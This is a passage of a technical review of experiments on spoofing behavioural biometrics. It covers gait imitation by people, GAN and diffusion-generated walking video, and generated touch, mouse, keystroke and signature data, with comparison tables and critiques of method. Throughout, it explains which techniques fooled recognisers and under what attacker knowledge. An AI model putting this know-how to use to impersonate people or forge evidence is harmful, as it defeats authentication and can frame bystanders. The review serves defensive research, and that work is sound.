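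The researchers tested every recorded walk against every target's system and kept the most successful walk for each system. On this measure, the average false match rate rose from 6% to 59%. The paper's review of related work gives a smaller range, 32% to 40%, but these figures seem to be averages of false matches and false rejections, which the results list separately.

The comparison between 6% and 59% exaggerates the effect of the collection, because the 6% is an average over ordinary strangers and the 59% comes from the best of 178 attempts. If each walk had a 1% chance of matching a given target well, 178 independent walks would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one good match. Walks by the same person are not independent, so choosing the best has a smaller effect than this, though still some. A fairer baseline would take the best match for each target among the other 54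 users, to show how much the deliberate variations in walking style add to the natural variety of a crowd.

An attacker would also have to know which walk to use. The researchers found it by trying them all, but a locked phone may allow only a few attempts. They suggest that an attacker could compare the collection with a stolen recording of the target and pick the closest walk, but they did not test how often that walk would succeed. They also did not ask anyone to repeat a chosen walk on another day. However, a person's readings overlapped more between stretches of walking in the same style than between different styles, which makes repetition plausible.

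When the most resistant recognition program used only the accelerometer, none of the 178 walks in the collection raised the false match rate for 11 of the 55 users. When it used all four sensors, 18 users were unaffected, but for each of the other 37 the best walk achieved a false match rate of at least 50%. Kumar and colleagues expect a larger and more varied collection to work against more people. They also suggest combining a phone with a watch or a smart ring as a defence, but did not test this.

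### Why the results conflict

The experiments differed in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Sensor | Targets | Imitators and help | False matches, ordinary walkers | False matches, impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gafurov and colleagues | Hip | 100 | 100, in pairs; two attempts | 13% | No clear rise |
| Mjaaland | Hip | 1 | 7; video and scores | 6.2% | No lasting improvement |
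| Abdrabou and colleagues | Phone | Up to 15 | 15 of similar build; video | Not measured | 37.8% |
| Hadid and colleagues | Camera | 22 | 22 in the same overalls | 4% | 28% |
| Kumar and colleagues, treadmill | Phone | 18 | 1; treadmill and signal feedback | 4% | 26% |
| Kumar and colleagues, collection | Phone | 55 | 9; best of 178 walks | 6% | 59% |

What the imitators tried to match seems to have affected the results more than training did. Mjaaland's imitators practised for hours and mostly failed, while the nine people in the 2023 study did not practise for any target. In their review of earlier work, Kumar and colleagues report that some of Mjaaland's imitators came to look almost like the target while their sensor readings remained far from the target's. The imitators found numerical feedback more useful than video, but a single distance score does not show which part of the walk to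 correct. They also struggled to attend to several features at once. The treadmill made some features easier to control, and the researchers' instructions were more specific.

The same instruction can have opposite effects on different people. In the 2023 recordings, walking faster increased the number of peaks in one signal for one participant and reduced it for another. An imitator who copies a visible change in someone's stride may therefore move the phone's readings further from that person's. The treadmill researchers avoided this problem by first measuring how the imitator's readings changed with different ways of walking.

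The recognition methods differed too. Gafurov, Mjaaland and Muaaz compared the shape of individual walking cycles, so an imitator had to produce the right acceleration at each point in the stride. The treadmill and collection studies used systems that summarise eight or ten seconds of walking in numbers such as the average, the spread and the count of peaks. Many different walks can give similar summaries, which may make them easier to match. Kumar and colleagues also tried comparing whole cycles, but dropped the method because its error rates on their recordings were at least 20% even without an attack. Nobody knows, therefore, whether their imitator could have fooled the kind of system that the mimes failed to fool.

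Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies chose targets. Gafurov's participants did not choose partners for similarity, and imitation barely helped them, but his software made many more false matches when it compared each person only with the person whose walk was most like theirs. Abdrabou's team paired people by build, and the 2023 study picked the best walk for each target. An attacker who wants to unlock one particular phone may have no suitable imitator, but has a much better chance if any of 100 phones will do.

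It is less clear what makes a suitable imitator. In the treadmill study, having a similar height and weight to the target seemed to help. In the 2023 study, the most affected users and the least affected users resembled the nine walkers about equally. Neither finding is strong evidence, because the first depends on one imitator and only 48 of the 55 users in the 2023 study gave their physical details.

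All these experiments used recognition methods that are now old. Kumar and colleagues left tests on deep-learning systems for future work, and nobody seems to have repeated the treadmill or clothing experiments on current neural networks. Neural networks that identify people from video still lose much of their accuracy when people change clothes, so matching the target's clothes may well continue to help an impostor. Phone systems based on neural networks may use timing details that a treadmill imitator would miss, or they may rely on new features that are easier to copy.

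## Experiments with generated walking video

Software that generates video is not limited by an impersonator's body, but its success depends on what it starts from: footage of the target walking, a single image of the target, or footage of somebody else. Researchers have tried all three since 2019, passing the generated frames straight to recognition software. Nobody showed a generated walk to a camera, so the results apply to injected data and false recordings but not to presentation attacks.

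### A false picture from the camera

In *Attacking Gait Recognition Systems via Silhouette Guided GANs*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who intercepts the video from a surveillance camera and replaces it with synthesised footage. Their GAN combined a recording of the target walking with a picture of the scene the camera was supposed to show, producing a video of the target walking through that scene. They designed the network to preserve the target's outline, movement and appearance, and tested the videos on two recognisers, GaitSet and CNN-Gait.

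He, Wang and colleagues later compared this attack with their own in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (2020). They list an average success rate of 82% for the synthesised video on ordinary walking from CASIA-B. The rate reached 92% at one oblique camera angle, but was only 65% to 68% when the camera pointed along the line of the walk.

The network started from a recording of the target's real walk, so it did not have to generate a gait from scratch. The result is evidence that software can redraw a walking person in another place and keep most of what a recogniser uses.

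### Replacing the walker and the walk

A forger who has no suitable footage of the target walking can use ordinary motion transfer, which copies the movements of one person, the source, onto images of another. The target then appears to walk as the source does. *CTrGAN* (Mahpod, Gaash and colleagues, 2022) aims to correct this with a network that converts the source's poses into poses typical of the target. An existing rendering program then turns these poses into pictures of the target.

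The researchers used CASIA-A, a dataset of 20 people, each filmed 12 times, from three directions. They trained the network on 13 of these people and used the other seven, who were not in the training data, as sources. They removed the background first, so the generated videos show only a figure.

The researchers tested the videos on three recognisers. GaitSet treats the frames as an unordered set, GaitPart analyses parts of the body separately, and GaitGL combines the whole outline with local detail. Each recogniser searched for the real recordings most similar to the generated video, and the attempt succeeded if the best match showed the target. The researchers rendered the videos with two programs, V2V and EDN, first using the source's own poses and then the converted ones.

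| Renderer | Poses | GaitPart | GaitSet | GaitGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2V | Source's own | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| V2V | Converted by CTrGAN | 84.7% | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| EDN | Source's own | 16.9% | 29.4% | 16.7% |
| EDN | Converted by CTrGAN | 18.9% | 62.8% | 36.4% |

Random guessing among 20 people would succeed 5% of the time, so ordinary transfer with V2V did no better than chance. However, for one target that Mahpod and colleagues examined in detail, GaitSet correctly identified the source behind every video, despite the target's appearance. An investigator with a gait recording of the source might therefore be able to tell whose movements a forged video used.

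With converted poses, V2V's videos matched the target in 57% to 85% of cases. The more than tenfold improvement that Mahpod and colleagues describe holds only for V2V. With EDN, the success rate roughly doubled on two of the three recognisers and barely changed on the third, GaitPart. GaitPart was the easiest to deceive with V2V's videos and the hardest with EDN's, so a recogniser that resists one generator may not resist another.

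Image quality hardly changed. On a common measure of similarity to real images, V2V scored 0.901 with the source's poses and 0.909 with the converted ones. A viewer judging the videos by their realism would have little reason to suspect that one showed the source's gait and the other the target's.

It is less clear how much of the success came from the walk itself. The network's pose format maps the surface of the body, so it includes the source's build as well as limb position. Ordinary transfer may have failed partly because it gave the target the source's outline, and the conversion may have succeeded partly by correcting this. The correction was not drastic, since the generated outlines still overlapped with the source's by 87% on average.

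The test conditions also favoured forgery. The recognisers had trained on recordings of all 20 people and had to assign every video to one of them. The network that generated the videos had also trained on recordings of the targets, and it could not have learned their gaits without those recordings.

Mahpod and colleagues also trained a detector to separate real videos from their generated ones by finding flaws in the images, not by comparing gaits. They trained it on three quarters of the people and tested it on the rest, where its accuracy averaged 96.2%. All the generated videos came from their own model, so the test does not show how well the detector would work on videos from another generator. At this accuracy, if errors were equally common for real and generated videos, an investigator searching for one forgery among 1,000 genuine recordings would probably find it, but would also wrongly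 flag about 38 of the genuine recordings.

### A walk from a single frame

Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing*, tried to generate a walk from much less source material. In their scenario, a political activist uses one photograph from the web to fabricate a video of an opponent in a scandalous place. A private citizen checks the video with a gait recogniser, gets a match and spreads the false story in good faith.

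Their experiment tested only part of this scenario and used no photographs or colour video. The targets were 34 people filmed on a treadmill, and a single silhouette from each recording stood in for the photograph. A network trained on 68 other people estimated the target's body shape from this silhouette and drew the outlines for a whole walking cycle. A recogniser the researchers built themselves attributed 69% of the generated walks to the right person, compared with 3% for guessing.

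They then adjusted the estimated shape to emphasise the target's resemblance to a few of the 68 people, which raised the figure to 78%. Among other things, this improved the arms, which the generator had drawn badly because the original silhouette gave too little information about them. Including too many people in the adjustment distorted the outlines and reduced recognition.

The network cannot have copied the targets' rhythm, because a single frame contains no movement and the timing of the generated walks was arbitrary. The matches must therefore have come mostly from build and posture. This fits the finding by Hanisch and colleagues that a single pose can be enough to identify someone. It also weakens the citizen's check in the scenario, because a match from such a recogniser would be poor evidence that the politician had ever walked that way.

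The rates would probably be lower for real photographs. A person in a web photograph may be sitting, facing the camera or wearing a long coat, whereas a treadmill recording gives a clean outline of someone in mid-stride. The frames also came from the same recordings that the researchers used to build the recogniser. Hirose and colleagues still have reason to worry about how little information was needed, because many people who have never published a video of themselves walking have a photograph online.

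### Generated walks as training data

Most work on generating gait data aims to help train recognisers rather than defeat them. Training requires recordings of many people in different clothes and from different angles, which are expensive to collect and raise privacy problems. In *GaitCrafter*, Mitra and Rawat (2025) trained a diffusion model on silhouettes of 74 people from CASIA-B. The model generates about one second of walking, roughly a full cycle, for a chosen person, camera angle and type of clothing. It can also blend the codes for several people to produce walkers who do not exist.

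Mitra and Rawat used GaitGL, a gait recogniser, to check whether the generated walks kept a person's identity. The generated walks of known people clustered around the real walks of the same people, with a similarity score of 0.753, where 1 would mean that GaitGL's feature vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. The paper gives no score for two real recordings of one person, or for recordings of two different people, so it is hard to say whether 0.753 is close enough to pass as the same person.

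The effect of generated walks on training is easier to interpret. A recogniser trained only on real walks had a rank-1 accuracy of 97.2% for normal walking, 94.3% for people with bags and 83.6% for people in coats. Adding generated walks of the same 74 people raised accuracy for coats to 84.5% but slightly lowered the other two figures. Adding walks of invented people worked better, raising accuracy for coats to 85.6% with little change for normal walking. The generated walks of known people may have contained little new information. Mitra and Rawat point out that CASIA-B already has several recordings of everyone, but they saw no significant improvement from these generated walks even when they kept only a fifth of each person's recordings.

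A recogniser trained only on invented people still reached 93.4%, 89.5% and 75.6% on the three kinds of real recording. Training on generated silhouettes can therefore give a recogniser most of what it needs to tell real people apart. This does not show that the silhouettes can imitate a particular person, and Mitra and Rawat did not test whether a recogniser would accept a generated walk as a real person's.

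*BarbieGait* (2026) relies more directly on measurement. It contains 521 virtual walkers, each copying a real person's skeleton, body shape and movements and shown in 100 outfits. It is also meant for training, particularly for recognising people who have changed clothes. A virtual copy that follows someone's measured movements should preserve their gait better than a walk that a network generates from one frame, but it requires far more data about the person.

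### Imitation and confusion

A gait recogniser can mistake one person for another even when their walks look nothing alike. He et al. showed this by replacing a few silhouettes in a recording with generated ones that exploited weaknesses in the recogniser GaitSet. The replacements looked like ordinary walking silhouettes.

Replacing one frame in 40 with a generated one reduced GaitSet's accuracy on CASIA-A from 67.8% to 28.3%. In a similar test on CASIA-B, the researchers inserted real silhouettes of other people instead, and accuracy fell only slightly. If the generated frames had caused errors by resembling another person, real frames of other people should have caused at least as many. The errors therefore came from the way the network processes images.

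Making GaitSet choose a particular wrong person was harder. With one frame in 40 replaced, it matched an ordinary walk to the chosen target in 15% of cases. This rose to 66% with one frame in ten and 78% with one in five. The last figure is close to the 82% for Jia and colleagues, but a person watching their synthesised video would see the target throughout, whereas four out of five frames in the other recording still show someone else.

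This kind of deception also depends on knowing the recogniser. He and colleagues had full knowledge of GaitSet, but when they gave the same altered recordings to GaitGAN, which compares gait energy images, its accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%. Those images average many frames, so a few unusual ones have little effect. The researchers replaced one frame in 40 for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether heavier changes would have worked on GaitGAN too.

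A good imitation should deceive recognisers that work in different ways, including ones its maker has never examined. CTrGAN partly meets this condition, since it was trained without any of the three recognisers used to test it. Their results differed widely, which suggests that the imitation was incomplete.

### Borrowing an identity for privacy

Hospitals and researchers sometimes share silhouettes instead of video because they believe an outline is anonymous. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to protect the people in such recordings. It uses a diffusion model to alter the silhouettes so that recognisers no longer link them to the original walker and tend to link them to a chosen other person instead. The tool targets another person because silhouettes altered only to differ from the original may no longer look human.

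The researchers took 15 people from CASIA-B as originals and two as targets, and made 120 pairs of recordings. For each test, they used two recognisers to guide the alterations and a third, with a different design and training dataset, to evaluate the result. Before each evaluation, they turned every grey pixel black or white to make sure the effect did not depend on faint marks that a simple clean-up would remove.

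The recognition model DeepGaitV2 matched 56.7% of the altered walks to the chosen target, the best impersonation result. The share it traced to the original person fell from 89.6% to 15.0%. GaitBase matched only 32.5% to the target and still identified the original person in 31.7% of cases. Averaged over three recognition models, 47.5% of the altered walks matched the target and 20.0% were still traced to the original person.

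Duan and colleagues also tried a version without a target. It hid people better, leaving 7.8% identifiable on average, but none of its walks matched the person who would have been the target. Gafurov found the same asymmetry in people who changed how they walked.

The tool works mainly by subtly changing the outline of the body. It largely preserves the original trunk shape and motion, so someone who knew the original walker might still recognise the walk. The altered silhouettes fool recognition systems that were not used to make them, but they do not reproduce the target's way of walking.

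The CASIA-B test used only two people as targets, and impersonation worked less well when the original and the target differed in clothing or camera angle. It was also weaker in a second test, on a clinical collection of 784 recordings from people screened for scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. When the researchers ranked these recordings by similarity to an original walk, the target's recording had a median rank of 338. After the alteration, its median rank was 92, so dozens of other recordings were usually still closer. The protection also lowered the accuracy of a scoliosis screening program from 91.4% to 74.2%.

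The tool takes about three minutes to alter 30 frames, so it suits video datasets prepared for release but not live cameras. Duan and colleagues say it is not for real-world impersonation. They recommend using consenting people or invented walkers as targets, and checking the altered video for matches to the wrong person before releasing it. This check matters because an altered walk that happens to match a bystander's could cast suspicion on them.

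### New bodies with the old gait

Other privacy tools replace the whole person in a colour video. In *StablePrivacy*, Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) regenerated people with a diffusion model but kept their poses, so that the video remained useful for training software to recognise actions. They tested with two versions of GaitBase whether the regenerated people could still be matched to the originals by gait. On MARS, a collection of pedestrian videos, the first version identified the right person in 24.7% of the original clips and 13.0% of the regenerated ones. The second version's rate fell from 22.4% to 12.8%.

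A little over half of the successful matches therefore survived. DeepPrivacy2, an older tool that also relies on poses, left slightly more (15.0% and 13.6%). Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that any method that preserves poses will leak some gait information. Their figures may underestimate the leak, because they did not retrain the recognisers on regenerated people.

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, found that their own tool, MOSAIC, also hid gait less well than other clues. After it replaced the people in 50 clips, a face recogniser linked 4.9% of them to the originals, recognisers of general appearance linked 24.5%, and a gait recogniser linked 42.6%. Random guessing would link 2%. The gait comparison was easier than a search across different days, because the recogniser matched two halves of the same clip.

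Neither result proves that the generated people kept the original stride. MOSAIC cuts the original person out of the video and fills the gap with someone else, so the gap preserves much of the original outline. StablePrivacy also fills the area that the original person occupied. GaitBase, which was used to test both tools, does not model the order of the frames, so the matches could come largely from build and posture.

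*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence about poses. Its system for smart glasses reduces each bystander to a skeleton of 17 points, which an outside service uses to animate a replacement person. A gait recogniser identified the right person from the original skeletons with 90.25% accuracy. The researchers then gave everyone standard body proportions, distorted the poses slightly and smoothed the movement. Accuracy fell to 26.20%, even though they had retrained the recogniser on the altered skeletons. Chance was about 2%, so the altered skeletons still held some identifying information. These results are for the skeletons that the service receives, and the finished video may reveal less.

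These findings agree with the failure of ordinary motion transfer in the experiment by Mahpod and colleagues. Generated video tends to keep the gait of whoever supplied the movement, whatever face or body the software adds. Comparing gaits could therefore expose a forgery in which an actor supplied the movement and the target only the appearance. But it could make a video like those of Jia and colleagues seem genuine, because the target also supplied the movement in those videos.

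### From silhouettes to a usable forgery

Success rates for impersonation vary widely, and the tests differed in what the software started with and what it had to produce.

| Study | Starting material | Output | Dataset | Matched to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Target's walk | Video in a new scene | CASIA-B | 82% |
| Mahpod and colleagues | Another person's walk | Video without a scene | CASIA-A | 19–85% |
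| Hirose and colleagues | One silhouette of the target | Silhouettes | Treadmill, 34 people | 69–78% |
| He and colleagues | Another person's walk, one frame in five replaced | Silhouettes | CASIA-B | 78% |
| Duan and colleagues | Another person's walk, altered | Silhouettes | CASIA-B | 33–57% |

The recogniser had to choose the nearest person from a small group that always included the target, so these percentages are not false match rates. A forgery that succeeds in this test could still fail to meet a login threshold, or match someone else's record more closely than the target's in a larger search.

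Three of the five studies gave the recogniser silhouettes directly. A forger fabricating evidence would need colour footage, and an investigator's software would then extract the silhouettes from it. This step could spoil a careful imitation or hide its faults. *RobustGait* compared four extraction programs and six recognisers, and found that the effect of image noise depended on which program was paired with which recogniser. A success rate for clean silhouettes may therefore not hold for footage, even with the same recogniser.

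Generated footage also has to look right to a person. *HumanScore* (2026) tested 13 video generators on 51 kinds of movement, using measures of anatomy and mechanics. All of them scored below real footage on movement, although the best already did very well on tests of appearance. The measures have some error because software must first reconstruct the body from the video, and it can mistake a blurred or hidden limb for an impossible movement. They also test whether any human could move that way, which is a lower standard than moving like a particular person. However, a distant surveillance camera might not show the faults in generated movement.

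No one in these experiments attacked a system in use, with its own cameras, thresholds and additional checks, or asked a forensic gait analyst to examine the results. The most relevant experiment, on gait transfer, used 20 people in videos of 352 by 240 pixels. Nobody seems to have repeated it with a current video generator and recogniser. Better rendering could make the target's gait more convincing, but the V2V results suggest it could also reproduce the source's gait more faithfully.

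## Experiments with generated signals from phones, headsets, mice, keyboards and pens

A recogniser for typing or phone movements receives a short stream of numbers instead of a picture. A sample of typing can have as few as 75 numbers, compared with more than a billion in ten seconds of high-definition video. A false sample therefore doesn't need a believable body or background, and a human viewer is unlikely to spot it. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* that people cannot tell whose hand moved a cursor from its path.

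An accelerometer measures only the phone's own motion, so an impostor must either move the phone in the right way or bypass the sensor and feed false readings into the device or its software. Most of these experiments, like the video experiments, skip that step and test only injected data. Physical devices can also deliver false input. *GANTouch* (Agrawal, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier team that trained a Lego robot to reproduce a target's swipes on a touchscreen. A USB device can also pose as a keyboard and send its own keystrokes, and *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026) examines typing rhythm as a way to detect this.

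### Random numbers that pass as a walk

Some impostors in these experiments have no recording of the target. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) assumed that the impostor could submit data to the recogniser but knew only the format it expected. They tested four kinds of recogniser on gait, touch, face and voice data. For many users, the gait recognisers accepted random numbers more often than they accepted real strangers. All four touch recognisers were highly vulnerable, while two of the face recognisers accepted random inputs about as often as they accepted strangers, or less often.

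A recogniser can accept random inputs, even ones no human could have produced, because it learns a boundary between one user's samples and other people's. Human movement produces only a small part of the possible combinations of numbers, and the recogniser gets no training examples from the rest. Large empty areas can lie on the user's side of the boundary, and the recogniser accepts any random input that falls there.

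*iCTGAN* repeated the gait test on three datasets. Averaged over four recognisers, the acceptance rate for random inputs was 12% for 30 people with a phone at the waist, 4.75% for 55 people with a phone in the pocket and 7.75% for 40 people with a smartwatch. The rates for individual recognisers ranged from zero to 24%.

Changing the training data removed most of the weakness. Zhao and colleagues had suggested adding artificial noise around the user's own samples and labelling it as impostor data. In the repeat test, this reduced the three averages to 1%, 0.25% and 3.75%. *iCTGAN* proposes using a GAN to generate more examples of other people's walking data, which reduced the averages further, to 0.75%, zero and 2.5%. Errors on real walking data stayed about the same, except that one neural network did noticeably worse on the watch data.

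A random input resembles nobody's walk, so when a recogniser accepts one, this suggests a badly drawn boundary rather than a good forgery. Recognisers that measure the distance to a stored walk may not have this weakness. *iCTGAN* cites an earlier study in which random inputs failed against them, but notes that they usually make more errors with real people. The researchers did not test whether their defence works against people who imitate a target, such as the treadmill walker trained by Kumar and colleagues.

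### Swipes built from other people's habits

Agrawal and colleagues gave the impostor slightly more information. The impostor had no recordings of the target, but could use public recordings of other people to generate swipe data within the normal human range, which the researchers compare to making a master key. The targets were 117 phone users, and the recognisers judged five consecutive swipes at a time.

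The false match rate for ordinary strangers ranged from 7% to 12% across four recognisers. It rose to between 24% and 34% for the data based on other people, and to between 9% and 27% for random numbers. The paper's abstract describes averages of 27.5% and 21.5% as increases, but they fit these ranges only if they are the rates themselves.

As a defence, the researchers trained the recognisers with extra generated examples of both the user and other people. This reduced the two ranges to 9–20% and 4–23%, but even the best result against the population-based data was no better than the usual rate for strangers.

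The recognisers also accepted real strangers from three other datasets more often than strangers from the dataset used for training. The other datasets used different phones and tasks, so the training data may not have included similar swipes. A low false match rate measured within one dataset can therefore be too optimistic even if nobody forges anything.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that touch recognition can tolerate fairly high error rates because a phone can keep checking its user. But repeated checks add little if their results are not independent. A recogniser that accepts a generated sample once will accept it again unless the system checks for repeated samples.

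More recent touch systems combine several kinds of evidence. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the screen's electrical readings, which vary with the shape of the finger, together with the phone's motion sensors. In tests with 38 people, the false match rate stayed below 0.90% when impostors imitated the target's touch, used an artificial finger or pressed the target's own finger to the screen. The tests did not include generated data. An impostor who injects generated data would have to supply finger and motion readings that are consistent with each other, which should be harder than forging either alone.

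*BeCAPTCHA* (2020) is about telling people from bots, so its generated swipes only had to look human, which is easier than imitating a particular person's swipes.

### Mouse movements copied from recordings

In the mouse study by Tan and colleagues, the impostor has compromised the target's computer and can record the cursor's movements. The recogniser runs on a remote server, and the impostor cannot inspect it or see its decisions. The researchers kept the impostor's recordings separate from those used to train the recogniser.

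They tested two recognisers, each on one dataset of 10 people and another of 23. One fed summary measurements of each movement to a support vector machine (SVM), a program that separates two groups of examples. The other was a neural network that read the sequence of speeds. Against ordinary strangers, the SVM's equal error rates were 23% and 24%, and the network's were 13% and 29%. The best published system at the time had rates of 10% and 13% on the same datasets.

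The study compared three approaches. The statistics-based method used simple statistics of the target's recorded movements, and the imitation-based method used a neural network trained on the recordings. The surrogate-based method used a substitute recogniser, trained by the researchers, to alter mouse movements. The table shows the share of movements that the real recognisers accepted as the target's.

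| Movements | 10 people, SVM | 10 people, network | 23 people, SVM | 23 people, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 59% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
| Statistics-based | 62% | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Imitation-based | 38–54% | 55–69% | 38–39% | 39–41% |
| Surrogate-based, different design from the real recogniser | 69–70% | 34–41% | 34–35% | 36–43% |
| Surrogate-based, same design | 92% | 82% | 67% | 59% |

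Tan and colleagues conclude that the neural-network methods consistently beat the simple statistics, but this held when the real recogniser was a network and not when it was an SVM. On the smaller dataset, the statistical method fooled the SVM more often than imitation did. On the larger one, it did about as well as imitation and better than a surrogate of a different design.

The first row is derived from the paper's false-alarm figures and serves as a baseline for the others. These recognisers rejected 30% to 48% of the target's own movements. On the smaller dataset, the network accepted the best imitations almost as often as the real person's movements. On the larger one, the SVM accepted 70% of the person's movements but only 39% of the imitations, so it could still distinguish many imitations from real movements.

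When the surrogate had the same design as the recogniser, its movements were accepted more often than the target's own in three of the four tests. On the smaller dataset, the SVM accepted 92% of the generated movements but only 59% of the real ones. Movements that pass more often than the person's own must succeed because of weaknesses in the recogniser, as did the altered silhouettes that defeated GaitSet. The impostor also knew much more in this version, including the type of recogniser, and had data from the same group of people used to train it.

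The researchers suggest that a server could switch at random between recognisers of different designs. A movement altered to fool one recogniser should set off few alarms in that one and many in the others. On the smaller dataset, movements made with an SVM surrogate set off the SVM 8% of the time and the network 66%. On the larger one, the rates were 38% and 80%, compared with 30% and 48% for the real user. The difference between recognisers is less striking on the larger dataset, and a system with so many false alarms would need a lot of data before it could rely on that difference.

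The paper does not give a false match rate for ordinary strangers at the thresholds used in these tests. The recognisers rejected genuine users at rates above their equal error rates, which suggests that the thresholds were strict. If so, strangers would have passed at rates below the equal error rates, and the generated movements probably increased false matches by a large amount.

Few other studies are available to check these results. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (Khan, Devlen and colleagues, 2023) reports a literature search that returned 581 results for "mouse dynamics" with "intrusion detection" and seven for "mouse dynamics" with "spoof attack".

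### Typing in another person's rhythm

Khan and colleagues cite 19th-century psychological experiments in which a dispatcher could identify telegraph operators from the sound of their keys. Research on forging keystroke rhythm with software goes back at least to 2012, and *QUACK!* lists a 2015 study on generated key-press timings.

Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola (2022), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack*, imagined an impostor, Bob, who knows Alice's password but must also type like her. They trained a GAN on the recorded typing of one person, who had contributed 15 sentences to a public collection. The recogniser, TypeNet, compares two sequences of 15 characters and classifies them as typed by the same person or by different people. They trained it on 25 of the collection's 168,000 typists.

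They generated timings for individual words and joined the words into sequences. In one condition they knew the order in which the target had typed the words, and in the other they put the words in random order.

| Comparison | Known order | Unknown order |
|---|---|---|
| Target's real typing with generated typing | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Generated typing with more generated typing | 94.5% | 96.0% |
| Other people's real typing with generated typing | 97.5% | 95.5% |

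The figures are TypeNet's accuracy. Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues interpret the first two rows as the share of comparisons that TypeNet classified as the same typist, and the last row as the share it classified as different typists. By that interpretation, the forgery passed about 95% of the time, and word order made little difference.

The paper does not report how often TypeNet matched ordinary strangers to the target, so the change in the false match rate can't be calculated. The closest substitute is in the last row, where TypeNet matched the generated typing to other people in 2.5% to 4.5% of cases. If strangers passed as the target about that often, 95% would be more than 20 times the usual rate.

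But this result is for a single target. The treadmill imitator's success varied greatly between targets, and typists may vary as much. The words also came from the target's recorded sentences. Changing their order makes the test harder, but it does not show whether the software could imitate the target typing words that were not in the recordings.

### Signatures in the air and on a tablet

A similar attempt with handwriting in the air mostly failed. For *Evaluating Deep Learning Models and Adversarial Attacks on Accelerometer-Based Gesture Authentication*, Huang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021) asked 46 people to hold a phone and write a signature in the air 50 times. An SVM matched 95% of the signatures to the right person, with a false match rate of 0.14%, and a neural network reached up to 94% accuracy.

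The impostor had real users' accelerometer recordings but no access to the recogniser. The researchers trained a GAN on such recordings and report that the neural network distinguished the generated signatures from real ones with nearly perfect accuracy. When they also mixed generated signatures into the training data, up to one for every real signature, accuracy on real signatures stayed between 92% and 95%.

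Huang and colleagues suspect that the generated signatures were too uniform, since real ones varied greatly. It is also unclear whether they trained a separate generator for each target. A generator trained on everyone's signatures may produce plausible gestures that match no real person's. If a recogniser rejects those, that is weak evidence that it could reject a copy of one person's signature.

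With a pen tablet, the verifier can compare speed and pressure as well as shape. A forger who has only seen a signature on paper must guess the speed and pressure. Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose (2007), in *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security*, tested software that had more information, because it assembled forgeries from recorded samples of the target's handwriting. These forgeries were at least as effective as those of the most skilled human forgers the researchers had found. The result may not apply exactly to signatures, because the targets had written phrases, and people practise signatures far more and often make them hard to read.

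Researchers use most synthetic signatures, like generated gait, to supplement scarce training data. They either invent writers or add variations of a real writer's signature. A verifier should ideally accept those variations, because they represent how the same person's signature changes from day to day. The more accurately they represent those changes, the closer they come to forgeries, but an improvement in a verifier's accuracy from training on them does not measure how often they would pass as the writer's own.

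### Synthetic headset users

Headset recordings can be used to identify one person among tens of thousands, and many are public. In *Generating Synthetic Behavioral Populations from XR Motion*, Wang and McMahan (2026) used one public collection, taking recordings of 100 participants who had assembled virtual construction toys. They blended the head and hand movements of pairs of participants in equal parts to produce 100 synthetic recordings, which they hope will save other researchers the cost of recruiting volunteers.

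They then trained a recogniser to treat each synthetic recording as a separate person. With 100 real participants, it identified the right person in 93% of cases for one assembly task and 94% for the other. With 200 people, real and synthetic together, accuracy was 91% and 89% respectively. The recogniser misclassified a synthetic person as one of the two source participants in only 1.4% to 6.9% of cases, depending on the task and the number of people.

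The recogniser had trained on the synthetic people and could give them as answers, so the study did not test impersonation. A real system would have no record of them, and the study does not show whether such a system would reject them or match them to one of their sources. The training and test data also came from different parts of the same recording, which makes identification easier than if they had come from different days.

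Nobody seems to have published a test of using generated motion to impersonate a particular headset user, although one may exist. Ibragimov and colleagues sort the privacy risks in the 134 papers they reviewed into five categories, none of which is impersonation. The papers cover what an observer can learn from someone's movements, rather than what the observer could do by reproducing them. Of the 62 papers about attacks, 49 concern recognition, such as linking two anonymous accounts to the same person.

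*MoSign* (Che, Carr and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a secret, changing mark in an avatar's movements so that a chosen person can check the user's identity while others see only an anonymous avatar.

### Individual motor signatures

Movement scientists have studied personal style in much simpler tasks than assembling toys. Słowiński, Zhai and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic similarity promotes interpersonal coordination in joint action*, used the mirror game, in which two players improvise movements together. The researchers also recorded people moving alone and measured how much of the time they moved at different speeds. They found that this profile, which they called an individual motor signature, was stable over time and differed between people. Two players coordinated better if their movements had similar characteristics.

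The team built a virtual partner, an avatar that plays the game with a human. Its software has to follow the human while moving in a given style. These aims conflict because a partner that follows perfectly takes on the human's style, and one that sticks rigidly to its own style stops cooperating.

Unlike a recording, a virtual partner can respond to another person, which would matter to anyone who wanted to pass as someone else in a live virtual meeting. But the scientists wanted to understand coordination rather than defeat a recogniser, and they did not measure false match rates. A distribution of speeds is also easier to imitate than a full recording because it leaves out the order of the movements. Two people could have the same distribution but accelerate at quite different moments.

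### What stolen recordings change

The experiments with phones, mice and keyboards make very different assumptions about what the impostor knows.

| Study | Signal | Impostor's data | People | Strangers accepted | Generated samples accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iCTGAN* | Gait | Format only | 30, 55 and 40 | No average given | 5–12% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Touch | Other people's recordings | 117 | 7–12% | 24–34% |
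| Tan and colleagues | Mouse | Target's recordings | 10 and 23 | 13–29% (equal error rate) | 26–70% |
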